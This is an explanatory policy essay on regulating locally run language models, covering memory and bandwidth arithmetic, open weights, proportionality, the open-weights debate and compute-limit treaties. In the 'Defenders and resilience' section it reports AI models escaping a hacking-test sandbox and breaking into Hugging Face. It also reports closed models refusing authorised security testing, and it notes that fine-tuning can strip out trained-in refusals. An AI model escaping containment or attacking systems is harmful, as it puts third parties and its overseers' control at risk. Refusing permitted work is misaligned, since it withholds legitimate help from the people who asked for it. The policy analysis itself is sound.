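# Should AI policy regulate language models that people run on their own computers?

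## How a language model runs on a personal computer, and where rules could apply

Local inference means running a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model on hardware that the user owns. Most people who use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, instead log in to an account, and a company runs the model for them in a data centre. That company can refuse a request, close an account and keep a record of every conversation. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over twenty million de-identified conversations to news organisations that were suing it. *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) uses the case to show that the provider keeps the records when it hosts the model. Someone who runs a model on their own laptop leaves no such records with a provider.

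AI policy has developed around data centres. In *Local AI Governance*, a review of the research literature, Sokhansanj (2025) argues that lawmakers and the engineers who design safeguards have mostly assumed that AI runs on machines that somebody can monitor. That assumption is becoming less true, and people disagree about how to respond. Some would leave models run on personal computers unregulated. Others would regulate how companies train and release models, to avoid policing home computers. A third group wants rules that apply directly to small local models. Judging between these positions requires knowing what a model physically is, how much computing power it needs, and who could be made to follow a rule at each stage from training to use.

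### Training, inference and weights

A language model is a long calculation that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the model, which means running enormous amounts of text through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) takes so many operations that only a large data centre can perform them.

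Inference means using the finished model. The user supplies some text, and the computer calculates a continuation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, without changing the weights. This requires only the file of weights, some free software and enough memory.

A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays under its developer's control, and customers normally reach it over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma object to classifying AI systems as simply open or closed, because a system has many components (computing power, training data, source code, weights, system prompts and more) and a developer can open each to a different degree. The two components that matter most for local inference are the weights and what they call operational control and records, meaning who runs the system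 and who holds the logs. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model holds the logs and can cut customers off, but a person who runs the same model at home has the weights, controls how the model is run and holds any logs.

Publishing a model's weights is also hard to reverse. Nobel and colleagues point out that once weights are public, the developer can no longer enforce safeguards on the copies, patch them or stop harmful uses.

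### How models get smaller, and how users change them

Quantisation shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely. Rounding might reduce a weight from 16 bits to 8, 4 or even 3. The model loses some quality, though Sokhansanj judges quantised models adequate for typical uses.

Distillation moves ability from a large model into a small one by training the small one on the large one's outputs. In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used its model R1, which needed several servers to run, to generate training text. It fine-tuned existing small models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families on that text and published the resulting models. The expensive training run still happened in a data centre, but some of the ability it produced ended up in files that fit on a personal computer. Ferrari describes the typical laptop model as distilled from a flagship model, quantised by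 a platform and sometimes altered again by a vendor, with no one tracking its lineage.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, on far less data than the original training used. It can teach a model the format of a hospital's radiology reports, or remove the refusals that the developer trained into it. Sokhansanj notes that people can fine-tune models on their own machines or on fairly cheap rented ones, using free tools, some of them point-and-click.

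### How much memory a model needs

Whether a model fits on a computer is mostly a matter of one sum:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits per parameter, a common setting for home use, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 30 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 15 billion bytes, or 15 GB. The calculation divides by 8 because a byte is 8 bits.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
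| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

Actual files are larger than these figures because common 4-bit formats keep some weights at higher precision and add scaling factors. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the calculation gives 35 GB, but ToolBrain's hardware guide *Mac Studio M4 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) puts the actual requirement at about 42 GB.

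The conversation also takes up memory. For every token in the context (the text the model is currently working with), the computer stores intermediate values from each layer of the network so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. A model with 48 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer per token, at two bytes each, needs about 200 kilobytes per token. A context of 30,000 tokens therefore adds roughly 6 GB. A context of 100,000 tokens adds roughly 20 GB, which is more than the weights of the 30-billion-parameter model in the table take up. Developers have ways to compress these stored values, but processing long documents remains among the tasks that home computers handle worst.

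### How fast it runs

Speed depends on a different number. To produce one token, the processor has to read the weights it uses out of memory, and on a home computer the reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The rate at which a machine can read its memory, its bandwidth, therefore sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A computer with a bandwidth of 300 GB per second, running a 15 GB model, can generate at most 300 ÷ 15 = 20 tokens a second. That is about 15 English words, which is faster than most people read. Manufacturers use bandwidth as a selling point. When Apple (2026) announced a new laptop chip in March, it said the chip's higher bandwidth made token generation faster. The bandwidth limit applies only to generating text. When the model takes in a long prompt, the computer can process many tokens in each pass over the weights, so the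 speed of its arithmetic matters more.

The calculation so far assumes a dense model, which uses all of its weights for every token. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design instead. Most of the network consists of separate blocks, called experts, and a small gating mechanism picks a few of them for each token, so the processor doesn't have to read the others for that token. If a 30-billion-parameter model activates only 3 billion parameters per token, the processor reads about 1.5 GB for each token at 4 bits. On the same 300 GB/s machine, the ceiling is then 200 tokens a second, compared with 20 for a dense model of the same size.

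Real speeds fall short of these ceilings, especially for mixture-of-experts models. The AI Bench (2026), a buying guide, estimates that a desktop with 819 GB/s of bandwidth runs a dense 70-billion-parameter model at 12 to 18 tokens a second, against a ceiling of about 20. For a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, it estimates 90 to 110 tokens a second, against a ceiling above 500. So the gain from the design is large in practice, but not tenfold or twentyfold.

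The design doesn't reduce the memory a model needs, since the next token may require any of the experts, but it does make it easier to split the model between different kinds of memory. Sokhansanj describes software that keeps part of such a model in a graphics card's fast, expensive memory and the rest in the computer's ordinary memory, which lets a gaming computer run models too large for the card alone.

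### What people can buy in late 2026

The table gives the memory and bandwidth of some machines on sale in late 2026. The last column is the ceiling for a dense 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The laptop figures come from Apple's *MacBook Pro Technical Specifications*, and the graphics card figures come from ToolBrain. The figures for the Mac Studio, a desktop that Apple announced in August, come from Apple (2026).

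| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MacBook Pro, M6 chip | 16–32 GB | 153–170 GB/s | about 11 tokens/s |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Pro chip | 24–64 GB | 307 GB/s | about 20 tokens/s |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max chip | 36–128 GB | 460–614 GB/s | 31–41 tokens/s |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | about 119 tokens/s |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra chip | up to 512 GB | up to 1,200 GB/s | 80 tokens/s |

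The gaming card is by far the fastest of these but has among the least memory. Apple's machines partly avoid that trade-off through unified memory, a single pool that the main processor and the graphics processor share. A model can in principle use nearly all of it, but the operating system needs some, and The AI Bench estimates that a Mac makes about two thirds available by default. On a 128 GB laptop that is about 85 GB, enough for a 120-billion-parameter model at 4 bits with room for a long conversation.

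Until recently, Apple had little competition in this part of the laptop market. In October 2026, Windows machines went on sale with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip, which Nvidia says also supports up to 128 GB of unified memory. Windows Central's *Absolutely everything I learned while testing RTX Spark for a week* lists six manufacturers at launch, all targeting high-end creators and developers. Ferrari expected that by the end of autumn there would be more than thirty different laptops able to run language models of roughly 120 billion parameters without a server connection.

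These computers are expensive. Microsoft's version starts at $2,600 (TechSpot, *Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra starts at $2,600, running Nvidia's RTX Spark chip*, 2026), and buyers pay a premium for configurations with more memory (Williams, *Microsoft RTX Spark Surface Laptop Ultra pre-orders open to rival MacBook Pro*, 2026). The cheapest MacBook Pro in the table has 16 GB of memory, which is too little to hold both a 15 GB model and an operating system. In late 2026, a good ordinary laptop can run a model with roughly 30 billion parameters, and the best laptops can run one with roughly 120 billion.

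### Open-weight does not mean laptop-sized

News coverage of open-weight models tends to focus on the largest ones, which anyone can download but not everyone can run at home. One example is Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It ranked fourth in the world on one widely used index in July 2026, and Moonshot published its full weights on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token (16 experts out of 896), according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

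Those weights come to about 1.4 TB, eleven times the memory of the best-equipped laptop. Quantisation cannot shrink them enough to fit. Moonshot already trained the model to work with 4-bit weights, and 1.4 TB is the size after that saving. Even at one bit per weight, which would probably ruin the model, the file would take 350 GB. Memory bandwidth is less of an obstacle than capacity. The active parameters amount to 52 GB per token, so a laptop with 614 GB/s of bandwidth could in theory produce nearly 12 tokens a second if it had enough memory to hold the weights. An owner could keep the file on the laptop's internal drive and read the experts from there as needed, but with a drive that delivers 10 GB a second, each token would take about five seconds and a one-page answer about an hour.

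In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI recommends running the model on 64 or more linked accelerators, the specialised chips used in data centres. That recommendation is for serving many customers efficiently, and a single user could run the model on less hardware. Apple advertises that owners can connect several Mac Studios and load the largest open-weight models across their combined memory. Three machines with 512 GB each would just hold Kimi K3, and four would leave spare memory for running it. The M5 Ultra version starts at $5,499 according to RedShark News (2026), so four would cost about $22,000 before any memory upgrades. A rich hobbyist or a small firm could do this without a provider. This is local inference by any definition, but most people don't have such hardware at home.

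Ordinary devices run smaller, distilled and quantised models, which trail frontier models by a disputed margin. The term "open models" covers both these and models that need a server room, so evidence about how capable or dangerous the larger models are does not necessarily apply to those that run on a laptop.

### Six points where a rule could act

When a company hosts a language model, regulators can act against that company. Ferrari lists several actions against DeepSeek's app in 2025. The German data protection authority concluded that the app was illegally sending users' data to China and asked Apple and Google to remove it from their app stores. Italian officials ordered DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data, and Australia banned the app on government devices. These actions don't affect someone who runs downloaded DeepSeek weights on their own hardware, because the model doesn't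 need to send data anywhere. Rules could still apply at six points when no company hosts the model.

1. Chips. A government can restrict who may buy the processors that large training runs depend on, as export controls aimed at Chinese data centres do.
2. Training. A law can place duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set number of FLOP (a compute threshold) or whose models show a tested level of dangerous ability (a capability threshold).
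3. Release. A law can set conditions that a developer must meet before publishing weights. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have come close to this for frontier models: in the view of Nobel and colleagues, it contained monitoring and post-release obligations that no open-weight developer could satisfy.
4. Hosting of files. Most people get weights from a few large websites, such as Hugging Face, or from a catalogue such as Microsoft's Foundry Local. A law could require these to check, label or remove models. Ferrari proposes that catalogues disclose what each model was distilled from and who has altered it since.
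5. Possession or running. A law could forbid people to keep or run certain models, require a licence, or require monitoring software on the device.
6. Harmful use. The law can punish what someone does with a model, such as fraud or breaking into a computer system, and much of it already applies whatever tool the offender used.

Rules on chips, training or release are upstream controls. They bind companies, and only a fairly small number of companies in the case of the most capable models. Release is the last point when a developer can still hold every copy of a model. A rule on possessing or running a model binds the computer's owner, who could be anyone with a decent laptop. Of the six kinds of rule, it is the only one that regulates local inference directly. The others affect it indirectly, by changing which models exist, which ones people can obtain, or what happens to people who do harm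 with them.

### The test of proportionality

Any of these rules would restrict somebody's freedom, and many legal systems judge such restrictions by asking whether they are proportionate. Courts in Germany, Canada and the European Union use versions of the test that differ in wording and strictness. In plain words it has four parts:

1. Does the rule serve a legitimate aim?
2. Does it work, in the sense of actually helping to achieve that aim?
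3. Is it the least restrictive of the means that would be effective?
4. Is the benefit worth the burden that the rule places on people?

Suppose a town bans lorries from a street so that residents can sleep. Protecting sleep is a legitimate aim, and the ban helps if lorries cause much of the noise. But the ban is hard to justify on the third question, because a ban from ten at night to six in the morning would protect sleep about as well and still allow daytime deliveries. If the town adopts the narrower ban, it must still answer the fourth question, whether quieter nights justify the burden on shops that relied on night deliveries. A rule has to pass all four parts, and the third requires comparing it with the other measures the government could have chosen.

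## The case for leaving local inference alone

People who would leave local inference alone mostly accept that someone can do harm with a language model. They think the law should apply only when that happens, and that people should otherwise be free to keep and run the models they choose. They give four reasons. First, running a model in private harms nobody. Second, privacy and independence from AI companies are worth protecting. Third, rules on models favour the large companies that can afford to comply. Fourth, people who defend computer systems need the same tools as the people who attack them. These reasons are independent, so rebutting one doesn't necessarily rebut the others.

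### The open letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter against restricting open-weight models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). According to the trade news site PPC Land, Trump administration officials had repeatedly considered limits on Chinese open-weight models. The letter's 25 initial signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, as The Next Web noted in *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. Google and OpenAI soon signed, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 names, including Ollama and LM Studio, which make popular free programs for running models at home. Anthropic had still not signed when Willison (2026) reviewed the letter in early August in *Open letters about AI development*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes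 a ban on open weights but wants mandatory safety testing of sufficiently capable models.

The signatories argue that open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one or paying a frontier company for every task. They say that competition between the firms that adapt and host these models also lowers prices, and that customers avoid being tied to one supplier. They also argue that openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety", because closed models can fail or fall into the wrong hands too, and outsiders may never find out.

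They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified copies are hard to trace. They want protections tied to demonstrated harms. They ask policymakers to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, avoid "premature restrictions on open models", and distinguish ordinary distillation from the unlawful copying of closed models.

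The letter is mainly about organisations and hardly mentions people who chat with models on their laptops, but it matters for local inference because home users can only run models that developers publish. A ban on new open weights would not affect the models people have already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind every year.

### A private act and a public risk

When someone runs a model at home, the computer does arithmetic and shows its owner some text. This affects nobody else until the owner uses the text, for example to send a fraudulent email, and the law already punishes fraud. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, gave an early and full version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was criticising *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences,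 for developers of the most capable models. Howard compared a model to a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never help to cause harm, and the law doesn't normally blame the toolmaker when it does. He would instead regulate high-risk applications, such as a medical system built on a model, and make the people responsible for them liable.

Yo Shavit, an AI policy researcher who had studied ways to monitor AI chips, wrote that exhaustive enforcement would require "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers", and called this unacceptable. Howard replied that controlling training would require exactly that, because thousands of people could link their gaming computers over the internet and train a model together. Frontier training still happens in data centres, so this worry looks less pressing for training than it did. It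 applies more strongly to inference, which needs only one computer.

The best reply to Howard is that, although nearly everyone who runs a model at home harms nobody, governments forbid people to own some things when a single bad owner could do enormous damage. Nobody may keep smallpox virus in a home freezer, however careful they are, because punishing someone who released it would come too late for the victims.

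Suppose ten million people run a certain model and one in a million of them, or ten people, wants to commit mass murder. If the model raises each one's chance of killing 100,000 people by one percentage point, the expected toll is 10 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 10,000 deaths. If the model can at most help each of those ten steal $10,000, the expected loss is at most $100,000, and the police can deal with the thefts. Only the model's capability differs between the two cases, so the argument that private use is harmless holds for weak models and fails for a sufficiently dangerous one.

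Howard's partial answer is to secure the other things an attacker would need besides the model. If someone could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a pathogen, he would add safeguards to the printers. He concedes this would be a big job, but thinks it would be smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers. The safeguards only help if they are in place before a dangerous model becomes available.

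### Privacy and independence

Someone who runs a model at home does not have to trust a company with the conversation or rely on it to keep the model available. A downloaded model would have kept working in June 2026, when the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model. The British government then began to assess how losing access to American models would affect the country, according to a Financial Times story cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026).

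Some professional work depends on running models locally. The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that it uses closed models for much of its drafting and analysis, but finds open weights important when data cannot leave the building. That includes privileged material (confidential communications between lawyers and clients) and work for which a court or regulator needs an audit trail. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing access to Chinese models would be a serious problem for research, since scientists can study and modify open models more freely.

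Rules about patient data often keep hospitals from using outside AI services. They prevent Lausanne University Hospital from sending such data out, so *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* tests only open models of 1 to 24 billion parameters. The four kinds of task it covers include translating medical text and supporting clinical decisions. *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction* describes fine-tuning models of up to 14 billion parameters on one gaming card, an Nvidia RTX 3090, to search reports of cancer scans for unexpected findings that a doctor should follow up. The researchers chose consumer hardware so that hospitals could train models on site, though they doubted that most British hospitals had even that card.

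Local models also work without an internet connection. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a small model on the phone, with no signal. A broadly drafted rule on running AI models could apply to this use too.

Privacy doesn't always require local inference, however. For *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, a team using Stanford Health Care's systems sent notes on lung patients to commercial models under contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that met American health privacy law. Hosted models may also be better at the task. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, the open-weight models did worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat at recognising when a radiology report rules out a condition. A privacy contract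 can't keep a model available if a government cuts off access, but it solves the main problem for many hospitals.

A government could also exempt professionals from a rule on home computers. Hospitals and law firms are easy to identify, and many institutions that host their own models use servers rather than laptops. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* describes one such system at a German university hospital. It had 322 users, and the hospital found it expensive to run. An exemption would be harder to write for people who have no licence to show an official, such as a journalist protecting a source or someone who wants to ask about an illness without telling a company. These people have some of the best reasons for wanting a private model.

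### What local models can do

These benefits would be small if laptop models couldn't answer people's questions. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Intelligence per Watt* on about a million queries. Half were prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. Most of the rest were reasoning questions in subjects such as mathematics and physics, with two smaller sets of exam questions. The researchers ran more than twenty local models, defined as those with at most 20 billion active parameters, on hardware ranging from an Apple desktop to data-centre chips. A chat answer counted as a success if another language model judged it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model. Answers to the other questions had to agree with a reference answer.

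By this measure, local models successfully answered 88.7% of the queries, assuming the user has all the models and picks the best one for each question. The table compares that figure with the results for single models and gives each model's approximate size at 4 bits per parameter.

| Local model | Weights at 4 bits | Queries answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 GB | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 GB | 60% |
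| gpt-oss-120b, the best single model | 60 GB | 71% |
| Best of 20+ models for each query | – | 89% |

The limit applies to active parameters, so it includes gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model that needs an expensive high-memory laptop. The 60% row is closer to what someone with an ordinary laptop would get. Local models have improved quickly, though. The best local model of 2023 answered 23% of the queries, and the best of 2024 answered 49%.

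The reasoning results are also less certain than the headline suggests. The share of the half-million reasoning questions that at least one local model solved is 88.3% in the main results but 63% in an appendix table. With the lower figure, the average across the chat and reasoning questions would be about 81%.

The main study leaves out much of what people now do with AI. It covers only single questions, not long conversations or agents that carry out multi-step tasks, and it excludes very long documents. Matching Qwen3-235B is also easier than matching the best closed model. The models in the study date from October 2025 or earlier, and both local and frontier models have improved since.

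Energy efficiency is little reason to run a given model at home. "Intelligence per Watt" reports that the accuracy per watt of local systems rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, but that data-centre chips still delivered at least 1.4 times as much when running the same models.

The study also had no way of measuring what people would lose under a ban. Most could put the same question to a hosted service and get an answer at least as good, but they would lose privacy, control and offline use. The researchers do acknowledge that misuse is harder to monitor when a model runs locally.

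### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers regulation to its own advantage. The best-known person making this charge about AI is David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI czar and still advises the White House from outside. In July 2026 he wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", as PPC Land reported. In August he called Amodei's proposals "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He predicted that models would wait for approval while China, without that constraint, moved ahead.

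If every new model needed a safety test with a fixed cost of $5 million, a team of ten with a few million dollars in the bank would have to stop releasing models. Anthropic would spend less than a hundredth of one percent of its annual revenue on each test, based on the $65 billion a year it was making in August, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn relays.

Howard had made a similar argument in 2023, and noted that many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google. He worried most that if AI became extremely capable, whoever had full access to the models could grow stronger than any state, and a licensing board would decide who got that access. If AI turned out to matter less, he thought some regulatory capture would be a shame, "but we can live with it". His main worry therefore concerns the most capable models, which are too big for a laptop, so leaving local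 inference alone would do little to prevent the concentration of power he feared.

Amodei answers the charge by saying that Anthropic has favoured rules that exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or that cover only the most advanced models. Mishcon de Reya considers this the right structure, but adds that AI labs shouldn't set the thresholds alone. Kahn's own reply is that safety rules rarely kill competition. Large chains probably find food safety and labour laws easier to comply with than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

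Both sides have commercial motives, and a company can profit from a rule that is also a good idea, so these motives don't settle whether to regulate local models. Axios observes that closed labs would gain from tighter scrutiny of open models. But open models increase demand for chips, and Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, points out that this benefits Nvidia, one of the letter's most prominent signatories.

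Exempting small developers is a fairly good answer to the charge that regulation favors large companies when the rule covers training or release. But a rule against running models locally would bring large providers more customers even with such exemptions, because it would burden users, and many of them would switch to a paid service.

### Defenders and resilience

The letter's signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find weaknesses and simulate attacks. Mishcon de Reya reports that commercial providers of closed models regularly refuse tasks in authorised security testing, where a client pays someone to attack its own systems, even when the tester has written permission. The firm says running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do such work.

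Restrictions on models can handicap defenders against hacking, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the model-hosting website Hugging Face. According to Mishcon de Reya, the defenders had only commercial models with restrictions on the skills they needed. Hugging Face still detected and contained the attack, so the incident doesn't show that defenders are helpless without unrestricted models.

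Equal access may help attackers more than defenders. Defenders have to cover every weakness because an attacker needs only one, and a small school district may have nobody to run the defensive tools. Amodei adds that biology may favour the attacker even more, since defending against a new virus can take years. Security testers could also get what they need without open weights if providers verified their identities and lifted the refusals for them. Mishcon de Reya leans towards that solution, though it would make testers dependent on providers again.

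The strongest argument for relying on defence holds even if defenders don't have the advantage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they argue that society needs protection that doesn't depend on keeping models away from bad actors. They call resilience the most neglected part of AI safety and want it to become central, alongside work on the models themselves.

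Kapoor and Narayanan explain the reasoning in more detail in an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Nuclear non-proliferation has partly worked because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and openly available models are months behind the most advanced ones. To delay the spread of dangerous abilities for longer, governments would have to license models, restrict open weights, and keep tightening the rules as the technology spread. Even then, a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could make the rules ineffective.

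Resilience works wherever the threat comes from. When computer worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and released security patches faster. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Fuzzers, which bombard software with odd inputs until it breaks, have long found flaws at a scale no human could match. They became core tools of defence even though anyone can download them. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also help against an attacker who never used AI.

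They would set a high bar for any measure that acts before harm has occurred and restricts people who aren't responsible for it. A rule on running models at home would do both. But they accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. So their position allows for combining resilience with some controls on AI companies.

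Kapoor and Narayanan's case is weakest on whether anyone will build the defences. They acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly protected, and that the American government has done little about it because resilience requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate. Leaving local inference alone is riskier until those defences are built.

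## The case for controlling training and release instead

Some of the people most worried about AI don't want governments to regulate what people run on home computers. They think governments can only avoid doing so by acting earlier, while models are still in data centres. If a laptop could one day run a model capable of helping to cause a catastrophe, a government would have to accept the danger or start checking what people run at home. It wouldn't face that choice if controls on training or release worked.

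The proposals vary widely in strictness. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, have drafted an international ban on large training runs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants compulsory safety tests but not a ban. Other researchers are looking for ways to publish models that lack the most dangerous knowledge.

### An agreement against large training runs

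In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI draft an agreement of fifteen articles, with commentary. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they think it could wipe out humanity. They want to postpone it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would run the inspections.

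Most of the limits apply to training compute and the number of chips in one place. The unit for chips is the H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs a report in advance, approved methods, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Needs no approval |
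| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Keeping chips worth more than 16 H100s together | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Running existing models | Allowed |

The limits on chips and training support each other. At a realistic efficiency, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone could hide a small cluster, but they would need a long time to break the ban with it. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

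The ban would start at a level of training compute that developers had already passed. By mid-2025, they had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute instead and set the limit low to leave a margin. They would leave existing models in use, partly because nobody could recall the published ones.

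States would enforce the agreement on each other with inspections and sanctions, and as a last resort with cyberattacks or air strikes on data centres. It could therefore lead to war even if it places few restrictions on laptop owners.

### What the draft would mean for consumer hardware

Scher and colleagues don't want to regulate ordinary computers. They say nobody would cross the 16-chip limit by accident with "a few old gaming consoles". Their timetable for registering hardware starts with clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, reaches clusters of 16 in the second year, and lists "Never" for a single H100.

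The articles are worded more loosely than that. Their definition of "AI chips" includes graphics processors and NPUs, the small AI circuits in many new laptops and phones, and it may include anything else that people can repurpose for AI. Several rules apply even to a single AI chip. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone transferred a chip, which, taken literally, includes a teenager selling a used gaming card. They would also have to track new chips from the factory until somebody installed them in a declared facility. Owners of broken chips could not sell the parts without permission.

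That is almost certainly a drafting problem. Another clause lets small numbers of chips stay outside monitored facilities, and the commentary discusses monitoring sales only above one H100-equivalent. It also identifies today's AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory, an expensive type that gaming cards and laptops don't use. The drafters leave the exact definition to an annex, and their choice could affect home users.

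The memory limit could cover some personal computers. A cluster is also covered if its chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A single laptop with 128 GB is far below that, but the three Mac Studios that would barely hold Kimi K3 have 1,536 GB in total. If Apple's unified memory counts as accelerator memory, their owner would exceed the limit after spending a small fraction of $500,000. The commentary suggests moving small clusters into larger data centres and letting their owners use them remotely, which would defeat the purpose for anyone who bought one for privacy.

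The agreement would also affect the computers people could buy later. It would restrict research into faster or more efficient AI chips, and the commentary mentions that governments might also need to restrict consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. People could keep their home computers, but new ones might stop getting better at AI.

### Why cheaper training would endanger home computers

Training a model to a given level of ability takes fewer operations each year, because researchers find better methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number falls by a factor of three each year, a figure they take from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho and colleagues (2024). The clusters that inspectors must watch therefore shrink at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to one H100 after about two and a half years, and to a tenth of an H100 after a little over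 four and a half.

A tenth of an H100 is roughly equivalent to a good gaming card. They write that if the trend continued, consumer computers would "eventually become dangerous" and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider doing so "certainly not morally desirable".

To see how long this might take, imagine a graphics card that does 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the card does about 3.2 × 10²¹ operations a year. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take it about 320 years. If the operations needed for the same ability fall threefold a year, the wait until one card can do the job in a year's training is:

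years = ln(320) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 5.2

| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same ability | Training time on one card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 320 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 35 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 4 years |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 16 months |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 5 months |

An owner with ten cards would get there in a little over three years, if the cards worked together perfectly.

### How much weight the estimate can bear

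The wait depends heavily on the rate, and is about eight years at twofold a year but two and a half years at tenfold. Ho and colleagues measured progress from 2012 to 2023, and only in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since found large gains in the later stages of training, which is a reason to expect a faster fall.

Recent data from OpenAI also show possible signs of acceleration. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of how well its models predict unseen text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks this could be a one-off, because OpenAI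 may have failed to enlarge its pre-training runs for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Either way, spending more on compute reduces the error, as do better methods, so the sevenfold figure can't simply replace the threefold one.

The wait is also longer because many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In an example with invented numbers, a technique makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient. Someone training on one graphics card would miss much of the benefit.

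Memory also limits what people can train on their own computers. The usual training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter because it stores several other numbers alongside each weight. A gaming card with 32 GB can therefore train a model with up to about 2 billion parameters, unless the owner uses memory-saving techniques, which usually slow training. If an ability needs a much larger model, a single card can't produce it with the usual method, however few operations the training takes.

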